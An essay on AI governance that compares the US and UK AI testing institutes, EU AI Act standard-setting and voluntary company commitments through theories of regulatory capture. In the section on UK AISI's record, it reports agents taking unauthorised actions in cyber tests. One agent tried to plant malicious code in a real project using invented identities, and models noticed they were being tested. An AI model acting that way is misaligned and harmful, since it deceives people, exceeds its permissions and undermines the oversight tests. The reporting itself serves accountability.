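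In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre got its present name in the autumn of 2026, when Trump told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order. The administration could change the centre's name and instructions so easily because no statute fixed either.

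In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older ones to fit the administration's AI action plan and the directives of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick had made the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. By then its staff had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST expected the agreements to encourage voluntary product improvements and help the government learn how American AI compared with foreign rivals. Its announcement set no pass mark and no consequence for a model that did badly.

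Six months later the centre was struggling, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 8 November. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked at the centre.

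Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a more detailed account from the news website The Information. About six months before October, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, its national cyber director, to help manage the centre. The administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, but they agree that control of the centre was moving to the White House.

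### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began with a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of progress had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute traces the companies' cooperation to a testing agreement reached at the summit.

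The UK's AI safety institute is a directorate of a government department, with no separate legal existence. Ministers later promised to put it on a statutory footing, but SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* explains that the aim was to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers. That law might not have let it demand a model. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The ten gaps it listed include the lack of any statutory power to obtain models, to require incident reports, or to restrict or halt a release.

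Britain's AI Security Institute is well funded by comparison. It reports funding of £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. By October 2025 it had tested over 30 models, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The AI Security Institute also publishes much more than CAISI does now. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of test results, and in May and June 2026 it published research on whether AI systems admit to being AI and whether they will become harder to oversee. But outsiders can't tell how much it holds back. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models for testing, the minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

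### Who tests first

The UK and US AI safety institutes once agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

The US government's treatment of Anthropic worried members in the same debate, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One of them complained that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act on an American order. Earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In July, researchers warned members of Parliament that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin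 School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

In September Anthropic did not give UK AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in the Commons. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two times within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

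Politico then reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports a senior official's explanation that the developers were American and that the administration had treated every new advanced model the same way. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the purpose was to make sure that American systems were secure before the models went to partners.

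That purpose makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is valuable to an attacker, and a government would like to repair its own systems before many people can use the model. But it isn't clear how much danger testing by a close ally would add, unless officials expected the British to leak or misuse the model.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed an 11 October report that the administration had withdrawn its request. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, this was 17 days after the request became public. The public had learned of both decisions from newspapers. Although the official had called the request a standing policy, British testers had no published rule they could use to challenge it or to predict whether it would return.

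### Lowi's questions, put to the testers

Neither country has a law specifying what an AI model must not be able to do. The Commons committee lists "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" as the first gap. If testers find that a model can break into a well-defended network, they can report it, but no statute determines whether that capability is acceptable.

The developer therefore sets the rule, usually in its own safety policy, which it can rewrite. UK AISI has some say because it advises companies on what it calls their "safety-related decisions". In the United States, the White House has started to make some of the decisions itself, one model at a time.

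Each agreement is between the government and one developer, and the people a model might harm take no part. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out, in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026), that UK AISI's testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The founding paper listed harm to society among the things to test for, but the people in such images could not insist on that testing, and the testers had no power to stop the release.

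Elected politicians have also had trouble getting access. In September the chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to UK AISI's director that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The committee needed the meeting to finish an inquiry.

Nobody can compel a company to act on a test result. Judicial review is nearly as weak, because a test report contains no orders and so leaves a court little to overturn. Outside scientists can check some of the work because UK AISI makes Inspect, its evaluation software, freely available, but the details of its most sensitive tests are confidential. These arrangements fall short of Lowi's standards, but they are less alarming than they would be in an agency with legal authority, because a bad test cannot close a business the way the poultry code threatened to close the Schechters'.

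### Does dependence on access soften the findings?

An institute that needs access to a company's next model has a reason not to embarrass the company over the current one. In Laffont and Tirole's economic model, the firm had to spend money on favours to buy a regulator's silence. An AI developer can apply pressure while spending much less, because it can refuse access and suffer little beyond some bad publicity, whereas UK AISI would lose much of its purpose if several companies refused.

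But silence is also worth less to the developer than it was to the firm in the model, because the institute's findings can't block a release or reduce a price. They can deter customers or help persuade legislators that voluntary testing is not enough, which may matter a lot to some companies and hardly at all to others.

UK AISI's recent record gives little support to the idea that it protects the companies it depends on. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had misbehaved during its cybersecurity tests in late July. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that testers recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs, 17 by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to persuade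 the person in charge. The attempt failed, and the institute identified no harm. The tests allowed internet access and ran with some safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour.

In October the institute published a fuller investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*. It found that telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make the misconduct less common. Newer Claude models behaved better, but their output also described the situation as a test more often, which makes the improvement harder to trust.

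OpenAI received similar treatment. On 29 September, during the dispute over access, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) described the institute's finding that the company's new model had attacked simulated open-source projects. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help.

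These publications count against the claim that dependence on access leads UK AISI to withhold unfavourable findings, but some of them are weaker evidence than they appear. The July misconduct happened in the institute's own test and reached people outside it, so concealment would have been risky. Anthropic also published an assessment of the incident in October, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The December result was consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and some customers may read a report of exceptional ability as a recommendation. A damaging finding that the developer disputed would be better evidence of independence.

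The American policy is a better explanation for why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 in September than a wish to punish the institute for what it had disclosed in August, though the order of events might suggest punishment. Anthropic wrote at the time that it was working with the US government to widen access, including to international partners, and OpenAI received the same request.

Open-weight models allow a more careful test of the claim that dependence on developers for access softens the AI Security Institute's findings. Anyone can download and run these models, so their developers can't threaten to withhold access. The institute evaluates them too, and in one comparison it found leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. If dependence softens its findings, the institute should criticize open models more harshly than closed ones with similar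 faults. A fair comparison would have to include the institute's unpublished results, which only the government could supply. Without them, the evidence rules out wholesale suppression much better than it rules out tactful wording or a delayed report.

A subtler worry is that testers share the industry's outlook. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Kwak's theory of cultural capture would lead one to look for such backgrounds, but they are also where most people learn to test these models. The testers' recent conclusions seem to differ from the industry's view of itself. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. *De ved mest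 om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026) presented it to Danish readers as an ominous warning that a new advance had accelerated AI development and that the people behind it risked losing control.

### What a company could gain from an institute

The institutes can be read as a more extreme case of Lowi's pattern. The industrial codes of 1933 rested on a nearly empty statute that the Supreme Court could strike down, while the institutes have no such statute. Officials negotiate with each developer separately, much as an agency with a vague mandate might settle with forty factories one by one. The American centre's assigned role includes serving as the industry's point of contact.

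This is partly right, because testing by private agreement, with no stated standard for the result, is a clear case of policy without law. But Lowi also objected to governments giving organised groups authority over other people. The cotton committees could ruin a tenant, and the Schechters were convicted under the poultry code. A testing agreement gives OpenAI no power over anybody. The company keeps the freedom any other has to sell a product that no law forbids. The main complaint here is that legislatures have left a public risk to private judgement, and they would have done so even if the institutes did not exist.

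Stigler's theory suggests that companies have little reason to spend money capturing a testing institute, because it can't hand out subsidies, keep out competitors or fix prices. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes turning UK AISI into a regulator because that would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. Stigler would probably have added that a power to license models would give companies a reason to try to capture it.

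Companies can still benefit from working with the institutes, because a government test can make a company look responsible and the existence of testing can make legislation seem less urgent. In July 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach. He also noted that UK AISI already received recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A company that cooperates therefore helps ministers defend the voluntary system, whether or not it means to. Yew and Judge similarly argue that useful safety work can help delay regulation.

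OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. Companies rarely lobby for a better-funded regulator, so the request fits the idea that a tester without legal powers suits them. It also fits a simpler explanation, that OpenAI wants competent tests and the government can't do many on $10 million a year.

### Control by the White House

The visible pressure in the United States now comes mostly from the president's staff. CNBC reported in July 2026 that the administration had begun to decide which companies and other organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the participants in their own cybersecurity programmes. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official denied that the White House approves releases. *The White House is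 now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House called participation voluntary.

If the report is accurate, officials were telling the industry whom it could serve. The September request is better described as executive control, in which a president's staff directs a technical body, or the companies it tests, for its own purposes, than as capture. Capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, requires the industry to bring about the change by its own intent and action, and none of these accounts suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted the White House to choose their customers or to shut out British testers.

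Lowi's criticism still applies, because he objected to discretion without a stated standard, whoever benefited from it. But industry influence and White House control need different remedies. Making it harder for the centre's staff to take jobs at AI companies would not protect the centre from White House instructions. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish results would help more. Congress is considering bills that would establish the centre in statute.

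Executive control could also give industry another way to influence the centre. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, and that its findings might be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. A company with friends in the White House would then not need to persuade the testers. Proving that this had happened would require evidence that a company asked for a report to be dropped and that an official complied. The timing of the missing reports proves little, because the centre was also losing staff and directors between about April, when Kratsios and Cairncross were reportedly invited to help manage it, and August, by which time Congress was asking about the reports.

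Other people the Associated Press cited thought the move could help the centre. Trump has mostly kept his distance from AI safety, and officials who work near him might win the centre more prominence and perhaps a larger budget. The hope is reasonable because the centre is so small that the head of its parent institute runs it part-time. The centre already has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, and decision-makers are more likely to take its advice seriously if they know its staff.

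British experience gives the argument some support. UK AISI has had Downing Street's backing from the start, and its chief technology officer, Leung, also advises the prime minister. It has also had money and early access to models, and it has published steadily. Closeness to a head of government evidently need not keep a testing body from publishing. But UK AISI publishes because ministers allow it to, and no statute would stop a later prime minister from ending the practice. The American centre moved closer to the White House after its public reports had stopped, and in early November it still had $10 million a year and no permanent director.

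## European AI standards and the code of practice

Unlike the US federal government and the United Kingdom, the European Union has a general law on AI, with fines for companies that break it. A large part of this law, the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, concerns high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or helps to run a power grid. Many of the Act's duties are broad, and private bodies write much of the detail about what companies must do.

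### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Article 9 applies to the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts it on the market under its own name. The provider has to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk and does not say who judges it.

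The EU expected technical standards to fill gaps like this one. Since 1985 its product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the details to private European standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, points out in *Bias baked in* (2025) that these standards used to deal with physical safety, such as whether a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights as well.

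In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management. They gave the work to JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. Its draft on risk management, the subject of Article 9, is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went to the national standards bodies of 34 countries for comment in May. Under the draft, a provider must identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, test the system, reduce the risks and keep monitoring them after sale. The provider must also set objective criteria for the risk it will accept, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

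The legislators left the question of acceptable risk to the standards bodies, and the committee now proposes to leave it to each company. One seller of hiring software might accept a product that wrongly rejects suitable women up to 2 percentage points more often than suitable men, while another might accept a gap of up to 6 points. Both could probably comply with the current draft if they took account of the state of the art and documented their reasons. The draft's guidance on interference with fundamental rights is in an annex marked "informative", so companies need not follow it.

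A finished standard has no legal effect until the European Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. After that, according to the Commission's revised request of 2025, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the duties the standard covers. An authority that thinks the system breaks the law has to show why. A company may prove compliance another way, but most will prefer the standard because it is easier and safer.

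The European Commission described its review in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Its checklist requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to avoid interpreting the law. It's hard to see how any standard on Article 9 could meet both requirements. The committee would be interpreting the statute if it named an acceptable level of risk, but if it named none, the company would make the most important choice itself.

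### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no document showing whom the experts worked for.

Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as members, and added a few names from sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had one person each, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

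The Commission put the committee's membership at more than 200, so the search missed over a quarter of it. According to the report, there is no reason to assume that the people who list the committee on LinkedIn are unusual. This is doubtful, because consultants looking for clients have more reason to advertise their membership than civil servants do. The headline figure also counts consultants as industry, and without them the share falls to 38 per cent. However, consultants don't have to reveal their clients, and some may well work for the same large companies.

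According to the European Commission, a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025 showed instead that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But the results are on a platform that outsiders can't enter, and some of the independents may be consultants. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry supplied most of the participants. It called this a functional feature of highly technical standards, and added that civil society was better represented than in work on other safety laws. CEN and CENELEC have replied that they did more than usual to inform the public, with a website, an online group and a newsletter.

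Who writes the text and who votes probably matter more than headcounts. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the drafting and at most five write the text. National delegations hold the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts from different countries defending each other's comments when they worked for the same company. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. They had to present their national body's agreed position, but industry was strong in those bodies too. Only two of the 89 members of the British AI committee came from civil society.

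EU law gives four organisations the right to take part in standard-setting on behalf of small businesses, consumers, environmentalists and trade unions. They cannot vote but have some influence. The small-business organisation runs the working group on risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the one on inclusiveness. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts.

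### A dispute that the largest companies lost

In one documented dispute, big American companies did not get the standard they wanted. International standards bodies had already published ISO/IEC 42001, edited by a Microsoft employee, as a general standard for managing AI inside an organisation. According to an expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21, the companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the quality-management standard under the AI Act. Firms that already followed it would then have had little more to do to comply.

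The international standard treats risk mainly as a risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed damage to somebody's rights against its own lost profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote a different one, borrowing from the international text where it fitted. Anyone who claims that industry has captured the process has to explain this outcome, since identifiable companies pushed for a policy and officials stopped them.

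The argument did delay work on quality management by more than a year, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate. But the argument is a poor explanation for the committee's general lateness, because the quality-management standard, EN 18286, was the first to gain legal effect, on 14 October 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated that month, describes the other standards as still under development, so something else must have slowed them.

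### Late standards and a later law

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then a revised one. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to catch up. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that these included small drafting groups of experts who were already active. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explained that a draft that does well in the public enquiry can skip the final vote, leaving the committee to address the comments in the next version.

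American rulemaking offers stronger protection, because a US agency has to consider comments before it issues a rule. Under the European shortcut, a standard could gain legal effect while the committee still had objections to answer. CEN and CENELEC called the measure temporary and did not always use it. EN 18286, for example, went through a formal vote that closed in June 2026, according to the catalogue of iTeh Standards, which sells standards documents.

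The EU then postponed the deadlines for companies. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the first amendments to the AI Act, which took effect on 27 July. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, and Article 9 binds nobody before then. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, explains in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that one aim was to let companies have the standards before they had to meet the requirements.

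This helped companies, particularly small ones that can't risk guessing what the law means. But it also meant that a private committee's lateness postponed a public law. Companies that would rather have no rules gained sixteen months or more, whoever was to blame for the delay.

Some critics of the Act were unhappy too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. That time may not be enough, because iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The Commission would have six months to review the standard, and companies would have to adapt in the time left.

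### How the code of practice came about

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Every provider must document its models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the models' capabilities. These duties are about as open-ended as those in Article 9.

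The Commission has not yet asked for harmonised standards on general-purpose models. Instead, the Act provides for a code of practice, which companies may use to show that they comply. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that following the code does not bring the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard does.

The EU AI Office began the drafting of the code of practice in September 2024. It appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They led four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, collected comments on each, and issued the final text in July 2025, about two months late.

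Model providers could also meet the chairs in workshops that were closed to other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argued that this gave big technology companies an unfair advantage in weakening the rules. In its published plan for the process, the Commission had justified the workshops by saying that providers were the code's main addressees, and had promised minutes to everyone else.

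The drafters of a code have good reason to ask a company privately whether a proposed test is feasible, since the company may have to describe a model it has not released. Minutes only partly address the complaint, because other people can read a company's claim but cannot dispute it in the room. However, independent chairs, rather than the companies, decided what went into each draft of the code. JTC 21 lacks this safeguard, so an expert employed by a company can edit the standard that the company will follow.

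### What changed, and who signed

The most disputed change concerned discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that every provider of a highly capable model had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that providers could consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final text requires providers to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but it names only four risks that they must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

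Companies had lobbied for a shorter list, so the change is consistent with capture. It also has a legitimate explanation, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even a simple, badly designed hiring program can discriminate. Proving capture would require showing that the chairs had no such reason, or that they would have acted differently without the companies' pressure.

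The final code handles acceptable risk much as the draft standard does. Each company has to write down how it will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, justify its criteria, and send the document to the AI Office. The code adds a requirement that outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must find its own way to show that it does.

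The complaints that the code was too strict and that industry had weakened it can both be sincere. They can't easily both be right about the same provisions, but one chapter could be too strict and another too weak. The split among companies at least shows that industry had no single position for the chairs to adopt.

### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had powers that neither CAISI nor UK AISI has. It can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, obtain access to the model to evaluate it, and require the company to reduce a risk. If necessary, the Commission can restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act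 Update* (2026), the summer's amendments further widened the office's enforcement role.

These powers cover models on the European market. They would probably not cover a model that a company supplies only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September. So a developer can still keep the AI Office from testing a model, but only by giving up European customers for it.

Enforcement is at an early stage. In September the European AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act, met to discuss enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) likens the meeting's agenda to the operating plan of a regulator with cases already open. The comparison may be apt, but an agenda is much weaker evidence of enforcement than an order or a fine.

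The first outside checks have concerned the Commission's conduct. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) describes a complaint about whether the code and the Commission's guidelines match the Act, including its requirements on reporting energy use. The complainant also wanted the Commission to formally adopt the code, which would give it general validity across the EU. In October, the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the end of an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy consumption. The Ombudsman can put public pressure on the Commission but can't order it to act.

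### What industry knows, and what it gets to decide

The Commission defends industry's role mainly by arguing that nobody else knows enough to write the standards. Turning a legal duty into a technical specification takes detailed knowledge of how AI systems work, and most of the people who will use the standards are in private companies. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it could not apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude the companies that make AI systems.

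This argument is partly convincing. A rule that demands an impossible test helps nobody, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's early reliance on company engineers had the same justification. But some of the questions JTC 21 must answer are not about engineering. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and that 50 of the men and 30 of the women are suitable. Software that accepts 90 per cent of suitable applicants and 10 per cent of unsuitable ones, whatever their sex, will accept 50 men and 34 women.

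Whether that result is fair depends on what fairness means. The software makes mistakes at the same rate for both sexes but accepts men much more often. To accept 50 women as well, it would have to accept at least 13 more unsuitable women, and it would then treat unsuitable women more leniently than unsuitable men. An engineer can calculate all of this, but choosing between equal error rates and equal acceptance rates is a decision about what people owe one another, and working for a software company doesn't make anyone better at making it.

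*Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of European standards bodies in the AI Act, describes a dilemma that commentators see for the committee. The committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to settle such questions itself, but if it waits for groups with opposing interests to agree, it may wait for ever. The risk-management draft avoids the dilemma by specifying a procedure and leaving the result open. However, Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time of *Bias baked in*, admitted that focusing on process tends to make it harder to enforce an outcome.

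There is a case for not fixing one level of risk in the statute, because the Act covers both exam marking and power grids, and no single number could suit both. That is a reason to set levels separately for each use, but it doesn't follow that the seller should set them. The need for expertise justifies giving industry a seat and asking for its data, but not keeping the membership secret or letting companies decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

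### European limits on delegation

European law has a version of the non-delegation doctrine. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, let private-law bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that the authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, subject to its supervision, but not wide discretion to make policy. The Schechter brothers had won a similar argument about the poultry code in 1935.

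How far the Meroni doctrine restricts harmonised standards is unsettled. Defenders of the standards can argue that companies need not follow them and that the Commission takes the formal decision to give them legal effect. This argument works well for a standard on how to measure the flammability of a toy, but less well for one on acceptable risk, because the Commission told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with the technical substance of a standard that meets the legal requirements. If the final standard leaves acceptable risk to the provider, the company that the law is supposed to restrain will hold the discretion instead of the standards bodies.

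The courts have gone further on openness. In 2016, in a dispute over building materials in Ireland, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. CEN and CENELEC still relied on selling copies of their standards. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court ruled that the public interest in free access to the law outweighed the reasons for refusing.

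The Commission reads this ruling narrowly. It accepts that people must be able to see a standard once it has legal effect. But it argues that drafts, minutes and lists of participants are not yet law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, pointed out that the Court had taken no position on such documents.

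The European Ombudsman decided Corporate Europe Observatory's case on 25 November. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed the substance of their work, but she urged it to press them for more transparency. The decision is good evidence that officials followed their own procedures. It does less to address Lowi's concern, because he wanted people to see the bargaining over a rule before the rule took effect.

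### Lowi's questions in Brussels

Even with every fact about a hiring program, an outsider could not tell from Article 9 whether its remaining risk was acceptable. Other parts of the Act are clearer. They ban some practices outright and presume that a general-purpose model has systemic capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. The Act therefore mixes definite rules with broad delegation, as the Clean Air Act does.

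Where the Act is vague, the standards committee writes the procedure for high-risk systems, and independent chairs wrote the one for general-purpose models. In both cases, each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. This resembles a separate settlement with each factory more than the codes of 1933, which trade associations wrote for their whole industry. It could favour the company even more than such a settlement, since a factory owner had to negotiate.

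Job applicants, exam candidates and tenants have no direct part in writing the criteria, though some organisations try to speak for them. Equinet, which represents Europe's equality bodies, takes part in JTC 21. The EU gives the main consumer organisation for standards about €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but this covers all kinds of standards. One non-profit participant said it took nine months to get access to the committee's documents.

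The EU does best on compulsion and review. National authorities will be able to inspect and fine the providers of high-risk systems, member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard even after the Commission has approved it, and courts can interpret it. But most providers of high-risk systems will check their own compliance before they sell them. If a system rejects a suitable female applicant and the company has met its own criterion under an approved standard, an authority that wants to help her will have little except the word "acceptable" with which to overcome the presumption of conformity.

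## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

European authorities will at least have a statute to cite when they question a company about risk, while the US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary commitments. Presidents Biden and Trump both obtained such commitments from AI companies, and the British and South Korean governments obtained another set at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

### How governments obtain a promise

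Governments usually seek voluntary commitments when they want to act before they have a law. In May 2023 the Biden White House invited the heads of four AI companies to a meeting, and by 21 July seven companies had accepted eight commitments. The Trump administration's framework for testing new models took even less time. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to write it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft before the deadline. An agency making a binding rule would normally have had to publish the draft and let anyone comment.

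Because a company can refuse, officials have to find wording that it will accept, and small phrases can matter a great deal. The 2023 commitments that concerned particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were already on the market, so those commitments did not cover them, and a company could keep them without changing its existing products.

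The announcement lets the government show that it has done something, and it makes the companies look responsible and may delay a law they would like less. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the leading developers saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". By September Trump also had reasons to want an agreement, because midterm elections were five weeks away and a poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) found that 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

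Speed is the best argument for such promises. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson described an earlier congressional task force's proposals as "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. A promise secured in two months may do some good while Congress is still debating, but it can also give Congress a reason to delay.

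### What the companies promised

| Arrangement | Companies | Main promise | When a company must hold back a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test new models, protect them from theft, report their abilities and limits | No rule |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | When it cannot keep risk below its own threshold |
| US testing framework, August 2026 | No public list | Give the government up to 30 days' access before release | No public rule |
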